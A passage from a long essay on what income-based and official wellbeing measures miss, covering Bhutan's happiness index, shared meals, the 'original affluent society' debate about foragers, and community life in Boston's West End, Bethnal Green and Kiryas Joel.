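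Bhutan's index counts people as happy if they meet its standards in any two-thirds of the total. A Bhutanese woman could fall short on everything under community vitality, culture and time use and still count as happy, because the other six domains make up two-thirds of the total. Bhutan measures companionship far more carefully than most countries do, but its index can classify someone with no companionship as happy.

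Using local ideas also raises the question of whose ideas count as local. In the late 1980s the Bhutanese government enforced Driglam Namzha throughout the country, including on Nepali-speaking people in the south, who had their own customs. Around 100,000 of them fled or were expelled in the years that followed. The code accounts for only a small part of the index, but those families never considered it part of living well.

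Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, tried something similar after years on the UN's list of least developed countries. In a pilot study published in 2012, its national council of chiefs and its statistics office asked people about traditional culture, community life, and access to land and other natural resources. The questions covered customary land, local languages, traditional stories and games, and the pigs and woven mats that families exchange at ceremonies. People who lived on customary land and took part in ceremonies reported being happier on average, although the survey couldn't show that the land or the ceremonies made them happier.

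Questions like these solve much of the recognition problem in one place. The chiefs knew that a pig in Vanuatu may be a gift that binds two families together, while a visiting economist might have recorded it as livestock. But a measure that relies on such local knowledge is hard to use elsewhere. We would learn nothing about companionship in Ohio by counting ceremonial pigs, and we might not learn much about young people in Vanuatu's capital, who meet their friends in other ways.

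### An everyday practice that indexes had missed

Shared meals are a promising compromise because people eat together almost everywhere and an outsider can count how often they do. But nobody had asked about shared meals worldwide before Gallup's 2022 survey, and De Neve and colleagues knew of hardly any earlier research that used the American time-use data to study eating alone.

Sharing meals was strongly related to life satisfaction. Across countries, one more shared meal a week went with a life rating about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. People who ate every lunch and dinner alone rated their lives 4.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for those who shared one meal and 6.1 for those who shared thirteen. The link held in almost every region after the researchers allowed for income, education, employment and household size. The number of meals people shared explained more of the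 differences in their life ratings than their income or unemployment did.

National income explained less than 5% of the differences between countries in how often people ate together. Senegal ranked highest, with 11.7 shared meals a week. An index based on income could not have picked up shared meals indirectly, so someone had to think of asking about them. It is encouraging that an important omission can be easy to repair, but worrying that this one lasted for decades despite the many researchers in the field, and nobody knows how many others remain.

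The Global Flourishing Study, the largest new survey of wellbeing, covers a wider range of topics. Led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, it published its first results in 2025, from about 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. It has two questions on each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average, at about 8.1 out of 10, and Japan the lowest, at about 5.9. Several middle-income countries scored higher than much richer ones, and in many places young adults had the lowest scores.

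A ranking by income would look very different, so the extra questions clearly change the order. It is less clear how far to trust the new order, because some Japanese people told Mathews it was bad manners to call oneself happy. The relationship questions are also about whether people are content with their friendships, and someone who has never had a close friend might say yes.

The most official attempt so far is *Counting What Counts* (2026), published in May 2026 by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the Secretary-General appointed. It proposes 31 indicators, including life expectancy, unpaid housework, homicide, biodiversity and life satisfaction. It measures disrespect with a question about discrimination and harassment, and trust with a question about whether most people can be trusted. Its only indicator of present social cohesion is the share of people who felt lonely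 for much of the previous day. The list therefore measures friendship only indirectly, through loneliness, and has no indicator for play.

The experts concede that social cohesion is "more nuanced than just loneliness" and ask statisticians to develop something better. They also recognise that wellbeing is partly collective and that adding up individual experiences can't capture all of it. The gap comes from their preference for indicators with agreed methods, regular data and wide coverage. That preference is sensible for a system that poor countries have to run, but it favours what statisticians already count. The group consulted De Neve, among other specialists, but didn't include shared meals in the list.

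The experts also could not agree on a single headline number to set beside GDP. One option they considered would start from household income, adjust it for inequality, and then reduce it wherever a country did badly on health, the environment or other dimensions. They note that nobody has yet worked out weights that reflect people's preferences for most of these other dimensions. At the end of June, member states were still discussing the scope of formal negotiations (United Nations, 2026).

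### When people start to pursue the number

If the UN did adopt a good indicator of companionship, the more successful it became, the greater the danger of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers them a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version starts to guide their choices instead. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up pacing the bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. A scientist who wanted to understand something begins to choose topics by how many citations they will bring.

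Value capture goes further than gaming a target because people lose sight of the difference between the measure and what it was meant to measure. A headteacher who drills pupils for a test may still know that drilling isn't education, and regret it. Nguyen also explains that simplified measures are attractive because people in different offices and countries can use them. Their designers make this possible by removing whatever only insiders would understand. A specification has to be usable in the same way, so it will tend to lose the tacit knowledge on which friendship and teasing depend.

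The number of shared meals would be easy to raise without making people better off. A government could set a goal of ten a week, and employers could close the office at noon to help meet it. The father in Ohio might come to think dinner was done once all four of them had sat down. In 1958 the Chinese government moved hundreds of millions of villagers into communal canteens. A survey that counted only meals eaten with others could have scored those villages highly as the famine began.

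We shouldn't exaggerate the danger, because few people know their country's score on any index, let alone live by it. There is better evidence that measures change how institutions behave. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that American law schools changed their admissions and spending to improve their place in a magazine's rankings. Leaving companionship out of an index is also risky, because officials who pursue a higher score will then neglect companionship. A rough measure may do more good than none if the people who use it remember what it was for.

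Value capture, however, undermines the case for asking people for the weights. Suppose society A publishes only its material score for fifty years, and its citizens gradually come to care about little else. Economists who then offered them imaginary choices might find that they gave companionship a weight of 0.1. With that weight, A beats B by 0.83 to 0.53. The economists would have correctly reported what the citizens want, but A's companionship score would still be 0.2.

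## Were foraging peoples poor?

Before wellbeing indexes existed, outsiders judged foreign societies by what they saw on arrival. In February 1834 Charles Darwin, the naturalist on HMS *Beagle*, was going ashore in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, when his boat pulled alongside a canoe carrying six people, naked in the rain. Their people lived on shellfish, small fish, berries and fungi, and slept on wet ground under a few branches and tufts of grass. Darwin wrote in his published journal that people often wonder "what pleasure in life some of the lower animals can enjoy", and that it was more reasonable to ask the same question about these Fuegians.

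Soon afterwards he reached a different conclusion. He saw no reason to think that the Fuegians were declining in number, so he inferred that they must have "a sufficient share of happiness", of whatever kind, to make life worth having. This argument does not require specifying what that happiness consists of. But a steady population shows only that births keep up with deaths, and people can keep having children even when their lives are miserable.

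The population didn't stay steady either. The people in the canoe were probably Yahgan, whose population the indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival puts at 3,000 in 1850, 1,000 in 1884 and 100 in 1916. Sailors and sealers had brought epidemic diseases, including measles and tuberculosis. Someone who applied Darwin's test in 1890 would have seen the effects of these diseases, but could not have learned whether the Yahgan had been happy before the epidemics.

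Darwin's own records suggest that the Fuegians felt domestic affection, though he wrote that they could not know the feeling of having a home, and still less domestic affection. In 1833 the *Beagle* brought home Jemmy Button, a young man whom the ship's captain had taken to England about three years before. When Jemmy met his mother, they stared at each other and she soon went to look after her canoe. Darwin thought two horses would have shown more feeling at being reunited. But another Fuegian told the crew that she had been inconsolable when Jemmy disappeared and had searched for him everywhere. A year later Jemmy was married, had plenty to eat and didn't want to return to England. He brought otter skins for two old friends on the *Beagle*, and his wife cried until he left the ship.

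### Wanting little

In the 1950s, anthropology textbooks still described foragers (people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food) as working without rest merely to survive. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins challenged this view at the 1966 "Man the Hunter" conference and developed his argument in a 1972 book chapter, *The Original Affluent Society*. He calls a society affluent if its people can easily satisfy their material wants. On this definition, scarcity depends on both what people want and what they can get, so they can escape it either by producing a great deal or by wanting little. Sahlins calls the second way the "Zen road" and argues that foragers took it.

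Foraging peoples had a practical reason to want few possessions, since most had to carry everything they owned. The Murngin of northern Australia generally valued small things more than big ones, and the ethnographer Lloyd Warner concluded that their "ultimate value" was freedom of movement. The !Kung of the Kalahari in southern Africa, one of the peoples known as Bushmen or San, made their tools from wood, bone and fibres that anyone could take, and borrowed what they didn't have.

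Sahlins also thought that European visitors mistook unfamiliar tastes for desperation. The explorer Charles Sturt came across Aboriginal Australians collecting large quantities of mimosa gum and decided they must have run out of anything better. George Grey, another explorer, pointed out that the gum was a favourite food. Large numbers of people could camp together only when it was in season, so the gathering Sturt saw was something like a festival.

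Wanting little may still be an adaptive preference. Sahlins replies that foragers had not suppressed a desire for possessions, because they had never developed one. That shows they weren't frustrated. But the man raised in a monastery isn't frustrated either, and we may still doubt that being content is enough for him to live well.

In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), the anthropologist David Kaplan doubts that foragers wanted so little. He quotes Jon Altman, who asked why foragers today seem to have insatiable demands for rifles, cars and televisions, and Polly Wiessner, who found that !Kung at /Xai/Xai highly valued most possessions, from beads to watches. This is weaker evidence than Kaplan suggests, because someone who wants a radio after seeing one didn't necessarily lack anything before. His better point is that Sahlins had little direct evidence of what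 foragers wanted. Sahlins mostly inferred it from how little they worked, and much of his argument therefore depends on how accurately other researchers had counted their working hours.

### Counting the hours

Two studies supplied most of the figures. In 1948 Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur recorded how Aboriginal people in two camps in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, spent their days. They observed six men and three women at Fish Creek for 14 days, and four men and four women at Hemple Bay for seven. That adds up to 182 days, or about six months, of one adult's life. They measured what people ate on only 11 days at Fish Creek and four at Hemple Bay.

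Starting in July 1964, Richard Lee spent four weeks observing a !Kung camp of about 40 people in the Dobe area of Botswana. He recorded when each person left to find food and when they returned, and he weighed the meat and plants they brought back.

| Camp | Work per adult per day | What counted as work | Food per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Creek | Men 3 h 44 min, women 3 h 50 min | Getting and preparing food, repairing weapons | 2,130 kcal |
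| Hemple Bay | Men 5 h 9 min, women 5 h 7 min | Getting and preparing food, repairing weapons | 2,160 kcal |
| Dobe | About 2 h 9 min | Hunting and gathering only | 2,140 kcal |

Lee estimated that the !Kung needed 1,975 kilocalories a day, and they seemed to get more than that by working about 15 hours a week. The result is more impressive because he studied them during a severe drought. Sahlins added reports from elsewhere, including James Woodburn's "very rough approximation" that the Hadza of Tanzania spent less than two hours a day getting food, and concluded that foragers typically worked three to five hours a day. They spent much of their remaining time sleeping, talking, visiting other camps and dancing. Hadza men gambled for days on end, sometimes losing the arrows they needed for hunting.

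The Arnhem Land figures can't support much of this. Kaplan reports that the researchers had collected the nine people at Fish Creek from a mission station, where they normally ate flour, rice and sugar, and persuaded them to live off the land. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of the food that they walked to the nearest settlement to buy flour and rice, and the researchers had to talk them out of eating it. The group had no children to feed. Sahlins had "serious reservations" about generalising from this study and relied on Lee's work to support it.

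Lee's study was less artificial, but it ended on 1 August, as the hardest months of the dry season were beginning. In his doctoral thesis he had written that for three months of the year the San came close to the precarious existence that people associate with foraging.

### What counts as work

The Dobe figure also left out the work done after food reached camp, such as cracking mongongo nuts (a !Kung staple), butchering meat, cooking, fetching water and collecting firewood. Sahlins mentions that the figure excludes cooking and toolmaking, but the short working week became famous without that caveat. When Lee later added these chores, the total came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Two other anthropologists, Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell, had been puzzled that the Alyawarra of central Australia needed two to five times as long as the !Kung to feed themselves in a similar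 desert. They then realised that most of the difference arose because they had counted food processing and Lee had not.

Even with this correction, the !Kung workload compares well with that of people in industrial countries if chores are counted for both, as a fair comparison requires. Lee pointed out that people in industrial countries do about 40 hours a week of housework, shopping and other chores on top of their paid jobs.

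Wiessner suggested also counting the time the !Kung spent keeping up their relationships, which she wrote can easily turn a 14-hour week into a 40-hour one. Kaplan agrees, and asks why walking to another camp to see a relative shouldn't count as work if lunch with a client does. One answer is Margaret Reid's test, which counts an activity as work if you could pay someone else to do it. A !Kung woman could in principle pay someone to crack her nuts, but not to visit her sister for her. But some visits were also a kind of insurance, since relatives in another camp might feed her in a bad year. A single visit could be work, insurance and pleasure at once, and we can't work out the share of each from how long it lasted.

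Free time could also mean very different things. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop around /Xai/Xai, and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had almost stopped looking for food, saying there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. They lounged, chatted and mended their tools. For much of the year the G/wi, another Kalahari people, rested in the shade from about 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. because the heat could kill them. A time-use survey would have recorded plenty of leisure in both places.

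### Hunger, dead children and violence

Several people who had lived with the !Kung disagreed with Lee about the food. Sahlins quotes at length Lorna Marshall's description of their "material plenty", but she had made an exception for food and water. She told the 1966 conference that the !Kung she knew were very thin and constantly worried about food. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with them, wrote that they complained of hunger at all times of year, though she also saw a great deal of leisure even in the worst season. She thought hunger contributed to many deaths from infection, although people rarely starved outright.

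Lee blamed the bleaker assessments partly on Western standards of height and weight, but conceded that !Kung children raised on milk and grain at cattle posts grew significantly taller. Bogin's *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"* (2011) reanalysed the 1960s data and found that nutrition and health were precarious at best, and at worst signs of a society in danger of extinction.

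Drought could be deadly for foraging peoples. George Silberbauer, who lived with the G/wi, reported that 37 of them died of dehydration in 1939 (cited in Quillette, 2017).

The strongest evidence against calling these societies affluent is how many children died. Howell found that about 20% of !Kung infants died before their first birthday, and Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes gives a similar or higher figure for pre-agricultural people in general. Kaplan cites the anthropologist Melvin Konner's estimates that half of all !Kung children died before growing up and that life expectancy at birth was about 30. At that rate, if each death were independent, a mother of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of raising them all.

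A visitor could easily miss the low life expectancy in such societies, because it comes largely from deaths in childhood, and many people who survive childhood live to be old. Kaplan quotes a calculation that even where life expectancy at birth is only 20, a third of those who reach 25 will live to 60. Grey, one of Sahlins's favourite sources, reported that Aboriginal Australians often reached 70, but explained within a page or two that he was leaving out the many who died in infancy. He also described two hungry seasons every year, shortly after the passage on abundant food that Sahlins quotes.

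Lee himself traced 22 killings over 50 years among the roughly 1,500 Dobe !Kung, a rate of 29 per 100,000 people a year. That is nearly three times the American murder rate at its peak in 1980. At that rate, a camp of 30 people would have a killing about once a century, but someone who knew 300 people would lose one of them to a killing roughly every 11 years.

By any reasonable material measure, then, the !Kung were poor, though they suffered more from hunger and early death than from endless work. The usual division between material and non-material goods is least helpful for child mortality. Demographers count it as a health statistic, but a mother whose child died also lost someone she loved, and neither Sahlins nor Kaplan discusses how that loss affected the rest of her life.

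### Newer time-use studies

A desert people and a farming people elsewhere differ in climate, customs and much else, so comparing them doesn't show what farming does to leisure. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers*, avoided much of this problem by studying one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Some Agta camps lived almost entirely by foraging, while in others people did a lot of paid work on their neighbours' rice farms. The researchers recorded what everyone in ten camps was doing four times a day, making 10,706 observations of 359 people.

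Adults spent 35% of daylight hours at leisure, 29% working outside camp, 24% on chores and 12% looking after children. Men and women had about the same amount of leisure, although men did more of the work outside camp and women did more of the chores and childcare.

The share of outside work that wasn't foraging ranged from none in some camps to 80% in others. The study estimates that people had less leisure at the 80% end than at the zero end, by about 15 percentage points of daylight time overall and about 22 points for women. The difference for men was small enough to be chance. The magazine Rice Today puts the overall difference at about ten hours a week.

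With only ten camps, the size of the effect is uncertain. The Agta also traded about half their meat and fish for rice and other goods. They got 1.4 kilograms of rice for each kilogram of meat, and the rice had about two and a half times the calories of the meat, so foragers with no farmers nearby might have had to work longer. Dyble and colleagues warn against treating leisure as affluence, but they note earlier findings that the more settled, agricultural camps had worse health and more child deaths. For the Agta, at least, giving up foraging seems to have made life harder in several ways.

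In *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (2019), Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich combined 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, several of which farmed, with national figures from 14 industrialised countries. Men's total work rose from about 45 hours a week where people produced mainly for themselves to about 55 where all their labour was commercial. Women worked nearly 55 hours throughout.

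Among the Agta, mainly women lost leisure, while in this larger comparison men's work increased. The studies are compatible, because planting rice for a neighbour is a different change from taking a full-time job in a city. Together they support Sahlins's claim that economic development often brings more work, but not a 15-hour week, since even the men with the least commercial work put in three times that.

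The hours worked are also a poor measure of how tiring the work was. Thomas Kraft and colleagues, in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), compared Hadza foragers and Tsimane farmers in Bolivia with other great apes. The people spent less time getting food than the apes did but used more energy on it each day. Sahlins may therefore have been right that foragers had a lot of free time but wrong that their work was gentle.

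### Holmberg and the Siriono

Sahlins also worried that anthropologists had arrived too late, after farmers and colonists had taken the best land and left the remaining foragers as "displaced persons" in places nobody else wanted. The Siriono of lowland Bolivia are an extreme case.

The American anthropologist Allan Holmberg lived among the Sirionó of eastern Bolivia in the early 1940s. In *Nomads of the Long Bow* (1950) he described people who were often hungry and quarrelled over food, had no clothes or musical instruments, and carried burning wood from camp to camp because they couldn't make fire. He presented them as an example of humanity in a raw state of nature.

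Charles Mann's history *1491* (2005), which draws on later fieldwork by the anthropologist Allyn Stearman, gives a different account. Influenza and smallpox had spread through Siriono villages in the 1920s and, by Mann's estimate, killed more than 95% of the population in less than a generation. At the same time, cattle ranchers were taking Siriono land, and soldiers were hunting down the Siriono and putting them in camps. Some of the people Holmberg travelled with were hiding in the forest from ranchers who had forced them to work.

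Holmberg may have been right that the Siriono he met were living badly. But he assumed he was seeing their traditional way of life, when much of what he saw was the result of a recent catastrophe. If nearly everyone who knows the songs dies, the survivors may have no music, and an observer who arrives 20 years later can't tell by looking whether they ever had any. A specification of wellbeing could therefore be right about the people we observe and still mislead us about whether others could live well in the same way.

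Disruption can make foraging look easier as well as harder. Sahlins noted that the people in Arnhem Land had metal tools and that depopulation may have left more wild food for the survivors.

### Sharing, autonomy and company

Hours and calories dominated the argument partly because both sides could count them. Sahlins and Kaplan also wrote about how people treated one another, but only in anecdotes, and neither proposed a way to weigh those anecdotes against a hungry season. They also had no ratings by the !Kung of their own lives, though researchers have since collected such ratings in other small-scale societies.

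Anecdotes about sharing among foragers can be interpreted in different ways. Darwin noticed that the Fuegians immediately tore up a shirt given to one of them to share it, and he thought such equality would keep them uncivilised for years. Sahlins treats foragers' "liberal customs of sharing" as part of their prosperity. Kaplan says the !Kung share largely because others constantly ask, and anyone who refuses risks being called stingy. Hunters who had killed several large animals would stop for a while and let others feed them. An elderly man who asked Lee for a blanket promised not to give it away, explaining that "today I am old and want something for myself".

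Kaplan quotes Patricia Draper, who despaired in her first months of fieldwork at the constant demands and bickering. But Draper wrote that outsiders wonder how the !Kung can stand each other "until one learns the cultural meaning" of the verbal assault. Like the teasing in Ohio, the demands could be hostile or a normal way for people who depend on each other to talk. They were probably sometimes one and sometimes the other, and a record of who gave meat to whom would not distinguish the two.

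Autonomy is equally hard to score. A !Kung man could decide each morning whether to hunt, and could stop for a month if his luck was bad, so he had more control over his time than most employees have. But he had far less choice about what kind of life to lead, and his neighbours kept a close watch on what he owned. By Hooker's definition, which requires important options, he might have less autonomy than an office worker with fixed hours.

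In the Agta study, adults spent 72% of their leisure within about ten metres of at least one other adult, and about half of these contacts were with people unrelated to them by blood or marriage. Abigail Page, one of the researchers, says in a University of Cambridge summary that this free time helps to explain how the Agta pass on so much skill and knowledge, though the study didn't test that idea. Being within ten metres of someone isn't the same as enjoying their company, but measuring proximity is a better way to start assessing non-material wellbeing than counting calories.

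The researchers recorded who was nearby only for people in camp. If a woman spent the morning planting rice beside three friends, she would appear to have lost a morning's leisure, but the figures couldn't show whether she had spent less time with other people.

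## What did official measures miss in communities classed as poor?

Researchers and reporters who looked more closely at three communities in Boston, London and New York State found a good deal that official measures had missed, even though the residents lived near the officials judging them and filled in census forms. Some of it was non-material, such as company and attachment to a place, and some consisted of ordinary goods that nobody had counted.

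### Boston's West End

In 1953 Boston's planners classed the West End, a crowded working-class district with many Italian-American families, as a slum. Five years later the city began to demolish 48 acres of it to make way for expensive apartments, and about 7,500 people had to leave. *Remembering the West End* (Ramsden and Smith, 2017) traces the slum classification to the American Public Health Association's standards for healthy housing. These required a home to be heated, ventilated, sanitary, free of pests and large enough for the people in it. Surveyors scored each building and mapped the results, and planners used the maps to mark whole areas for clearance.

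Reformers also believed that slums damaged people's minds. A 1939 study of Chicago had found many mental disorders concentrated in the run-down districts around the centre. In New Haven, Connecticut, doctors were treating people in the lowest social class for mental illness at three times the rate of the top two classes, 1,668 per 100,000 against 553. But people who become ill may lose their jobs and move into cheap housing, so these figures couldn't show that the housing had made anyone ill.

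The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the West End from October 1957 to May 1958 to learn how it felt to live in a slum, according to the West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*. He found that residents' strongest ties were to a group of people of their own sex they had grown up with. These ties were less intimate than a middle-class friendship between two people, but just as warm, and they probably carried more obligations. Marc Fried, a psychologist who studied the same residents, noticed that they treated the street as part of their home. A surveyor who counted people per room could have measured the crowding indoors correctly but missed the space where neighbours met.

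In *The Urban Villagers*, Gans (1962) called the district run-down and wrote that its people struggled with low incomes and poor education. He added, "Even so, it was by and large a good place to live."

The demolition let researchers measure what the residents had lost. Fried directed research for a project that the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann had set up to study how a whole community copes with a crisis. His team interviewed hundreds of people before and after they moved. The West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal* records that the team asked, among other things, whether people had felt sad or depressed when they moved, how long the feeling had lasted, and how they had felt when the buildings came down. A Mrs Borowski compared herself to a plant that dies when uprooted.

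Fried concluded in 1963 that most people's reactions to the move were literally grief, though their depth varied widely. Of 250 women, 26% still felt sad or depressed two years later, and another 20% had felt that way for six months to two years. In total, 46% of the women had suffered fairly severe grief, compared with 38% of 316 men.

The housing surveyors had clearly overlooked something, mostly non-material, that mattered a great deal to many residents. But grief reflects what people feel they have lost, not how well they were living before, and people also grieve for difficult parents. Some of the distress may also have come from being forced out by the city, often into housing that didn't suit them. And Gans arrived four years after the planners' verdict, when anyone eager to leave had had plenty of time to go.

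Studies of other relocations suggest that the way people are moved makes a large difference. Hawkins found that 88.6% of the people he interviewed had felt some grief about having to move, and 57.3% still felt some grief four years later. People who saw less of their best friends tended to feel stronger grief. By contrast, most of the people Kayongo-Male studied were quite pleased with their new surroundings. They had received generous compensation, and most had enough time to look for a new home.

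These researchers relied on what people said about their feelings. *Impact of residential displacement on healthcare access and mental health* (2017) instead measured how often New Yorkers used health services. Adults who had moved from gentrifying districts to poor ones made more emergency, hospital and mental-health visits for about five years afterwards. Some of them may already have been struggling when they moved, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the West Enders' grief as a product of Fried's questions.

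Still, not every district with bad housing was another West End. In 1967 researchers in Akron, Ohio, surveyed an area that the city planned to redevelop. Lindquist and Barresi (1970), in *Ghetto Residents and Urban Politics*, report that 46% of the 785 people who completed the attitude questions clearly favoured urban renewal and 26% opposed it. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said their close friends lived more than five blocks away, and a third said they never exchanged favours with neighbours. People who often exchanged favours were less keen on renewal than those who never did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

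Most of the Akron residents had not yet experienced the programme they were discussing, and some may have changed their minds once they had to move. Even so, the survey reveals a weakness in the case against slum clearance that Gans and Fried had made famous. Someone had to ask the residents to find out whether they were a close community or a collection of near-strangers, because neither housing standards nor a rule that bad housing usually hides a good community could show this.

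### Bethnal Green and Debden

After the Second World War, British planners wanted to relieve overcrowding and pollution by moving people and industry out of the big cities. In Bethnal Green, in London's East End, many families lived in cramped, dilapidated homes. Some moved to Debden, a new estate in Essex where they could have a house and a garden. Their housing was much better by any standard.

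The sociologists Michael Young and Peter Willmott counted how often people saw their relatives. In *Family and Kinship in East London* (1957), they described 41 families who had moved from Bethnal Green to Debden, which they called "Greenleigh". Before the move, the wives saw their own or their husbands' parents, brothers and sisters an average of 17.2 times a week. This fell to 3.0 in 1953 and 2.4 by 1955. The husbands' average fell from 15.0 to 3.3. Young and Willmott described Bethnal Green as a friendly place where daughters lived near their mothers and people knew everyone in the street, while at Debden neighbours watched each other through windows. They also maintained that most people wanted to stay in the East End.

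The fall in contact is too large to dismiss easily, although the starting figures relied on memory. Young first interviewed the families in 1953, and those whose notes survive had moved between 1948 and 1951. A count of visits, like a count of shared meals, also doesn't show whether people quarrelled or had a friendly chat.

Nearly sixty years later, the historian Jon Lawrence went back to the surviving interview notes. His *Inventing the 'Traditional Working Class'* (2016) argues that Bethnal Green's family and neighbourhood networks were much looser, and that moving to Essex changed people's lives less, than the book claimed. He summarises the evidence in *Family and Kinship in East London revisited* (Fabian Society, 2017). People in Bethnal Green often told Young that they kept themselves to themselves, which the book presents as a suburban habit. One said it so soon after others had that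 Young wrote "Again!" in the margin. Another woman said to him, "You don't bother with your in-laws much, do you?", evidently expecting him to agree.

Hardly any of the Debden families whose notes survive showed any wish to go back to Bethnal Green. They missed old friends and places, but they had known what they were choosing. The alternative was a flat, and they wanted a house, a garden and somewhere cleaner and safer for their children. George, a young haulage worker, would have liked people at Debden to talk to him a bit more, but he preferred living there because the air was clean and he could garden.

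Lawrence thinks that Young and Willmott discounted such testimony because of their politics. They hoped for a socialism built on self-reliant working-class communities, and they needed Bethnal Green to be one. If he is right, they saw more companionship in the old district than it had, even though they had spent time with people there. This was the reverse of the Boston surveyors' mistake. Young and Willmott do concede in their book that family relationships can become "intolerable" when they go wrong, but this had little effect on their general picture.

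Lawrence acknowledges that his own evidence is thin. The notes cover 37 cases, including only 11 of the book's 41 Debden families. The sociologist Jennifer Platt had already complained in 1971 that the original samples were far too small to support firm conclusions, and his are smaller. In The Many-Headed Monster's *The Voice of the People?* (2015), he defends his approach much as Young and Willmott answered Platt, by arguing that intensive interviews reveal things about individuals that make up for small numbers. Such interviews can show that some people in Bethnal Green avoided their neighbours, but not how many did.

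Both studies also left some people out. Young picked his Debden families at random from 129 tenant households that had come from Bethnal Green and had two children under 15. Parents of young children had the most to gain from a garden. His list probably didn't include families that had disliked the estate and already moved back, or the grandmothers who stayed in London. A young mother could decide that a house was worth seeing less of her family, but the grandmothers lost just as many visits without getting a house.

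Moving to Debden also brought non-material gains. Residents had privacy and their own front door, and Lawrence writes that they saw their well-built homes as proof that the state valued their lives. A housing official who counted only rooms would have missed part of the case for moving people and much of the case against it.

### Kiryas Joel, New York

Income statistics can be as incomplete as housing surveys. Most people in Kiryas Joel, a village 50 miles northwest of New York City, are Satmar Hasidim, members of a strictly observant Jewish sect. In 2011 The New York Times' *KJ Got the Numbers, Not the Image of the Poorest* reported that about 70% of the village's 21,000 residents lived below the federal poverty line, the highest share of any American place with more than 10,000 people. Yet the village had no slums or homeless people, and almost no crime. The second-highest share, 56%, was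 in Athens, Ohio, a university town where many of the people below the line are students.

A household is officially poor if its cash income falls below a line that rises with the number of people in it. In 2010 a salary of $35,000 put a couple far above the line, but a couple with six children and the same salary was below it. Women in Kiryas Joel marry young and do not use birth control, so the average household had nearly six people, and half the population was under 12. Most mothers stayed at home while their children were small, and many men spent years in religious study.

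The village has become less poor since the earlier estimates, according to the Census Bureau's figures for 2020 to 2024 in America by Numbers' *Kiryas Joel, New York*.

| | Reported in 2011 | 2020–24 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 21,000 | 38,916 |
| Share below the poverty line | About 70% | 37.6% |
| Median income | $17,929 (families) | $50,032 (households) |
| Income per person | $4,494 | $14,440 |
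| Median age | Under 12 | 15.7 |

Prices rose by nearly half between the two sets of figures, but incomes rose much faster. Better schooling may have helped. In 2011 only 39% of residents were high school graduates, while *Kiryas Joel by the Numbers*, from the Orthodox advocacy group OJPAC, gives a later figure of 63.2% for people aged 25 and over. The poverty rate is still about three times the national one. It also depends on whether one counts people or families. For 2019 to 2023, Data USA's *Kiryas Joel, NY* puts 40.2% of people below the poverty line, while NCES's *District Demographic Dashboard 2019-23* gives 33.3% of families in the village's school district. The gap would arise if the poorest families tended to have the most children.

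### How the village gets by

The village is orderly partly because neighbours give and lend each other a great deal. Charities in Kiryas Joel lend money without interest, and richer members buy things for poorer ones. The sociologist William Helmreich told The New York Times that nobody has to declare a baby carriage as income if someone else paid for it. Nearly half of the villagers with jobs worked for schools, many of them religious, and some accepted lower pay to work in a religious setting. Frieda Vizel, who grew up in the village, writes in *Is the Hasidic community poor?* that people prefer to buy from and hire one another, and that rich men often spend their money within the community.

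The official poverty measure also leaves out public assistance that isn't paid in cash. In 2011 about half the residents received food stamps, and a third had government health insurance and help with rent. The village usually votes as a bloc, which gives it influence with politicians. State and federal grants of $10 million paid for a 60-bed centre where mothers can rest for two weeks after giving birth. Nancy Calhoun, a state legislator from a neighbouring district, said the residents "are not truly poor in reality" and demanded an investigation into the grants.

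Gedalye Szegedin, the village administrator, replied that Kiryas Joel also saves taxpayers money, because most of its children attend religious schools. A neighbouring school district with about as many children cost the state around $50 million a year, while Kiryas Joel's cost it $5 million. He guessed, without doing the sums, that the costs and savings roughly cancelled out. This matters for fairness to taxpayers, but the residents' standard of living depends on what they receive, whoever pays for it.

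Food stamps, rent vouchers, loans and baby carriages are all material goods. Income figures missed them because nobody had added them up, though a statistician could do so without special knowledge of the community. This matters because some people have cited Kiryas Joel as evidence that people could live well in a subsistence future. If wages don't cover most of a family's food, rent and medical care, we can learn little from its orderly life about living on those wages alone.

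Residents may also need less money because they avoid some expensive ways of competing for status. Vizel points out that families there don't pay for nannies, winter holidays, hobbies or pets. The chief rabbi ruled that young men should not give diamond rings as engagement gifts and that a one-man band was enough for a wedding, partly to spare poorer couples embarrassment. These limits could have a non-material benefit, since nobody feels ashamed of not having a diamond ring if no one has one. That benefit would not appear in any single household's accounts.

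The rabbi's ban on diamond rings, however, suggests that people had been competing over them. Vizel says that being well off is important to everyone, and she describes designer strollers and beautifully dressed children in the Satmar community in Brooklyn. One of her examples of a cheaper life is that families save the cost of a second car because women don't drive. That could count as a lower cost of living, but a woman who wanted to drive could see it as a restriction.

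Some residents were poor by any standard. Joel Steinberg, a resident of the village, told The New York Times about a neighbour who went door to door asking for help. The man had received two utility shutoff warnings, he was behind on school fees, and his food stamps ran out before the end of each month. Steinberg also said the community's main project before Passover was raising money for food. That is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's statement that nobody there had to go hungry, unless the charity reached everyone in time.

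Vizel reports that men go to the synagogue three times a day and talk a good deal there about jobs, investments and credit cards. As with the !Kung's visits to relatives, the company is probably both enjoyable and useful, but income figures can reflect only the practical benefit.

### What outsiders can't see, and what it costs to leave

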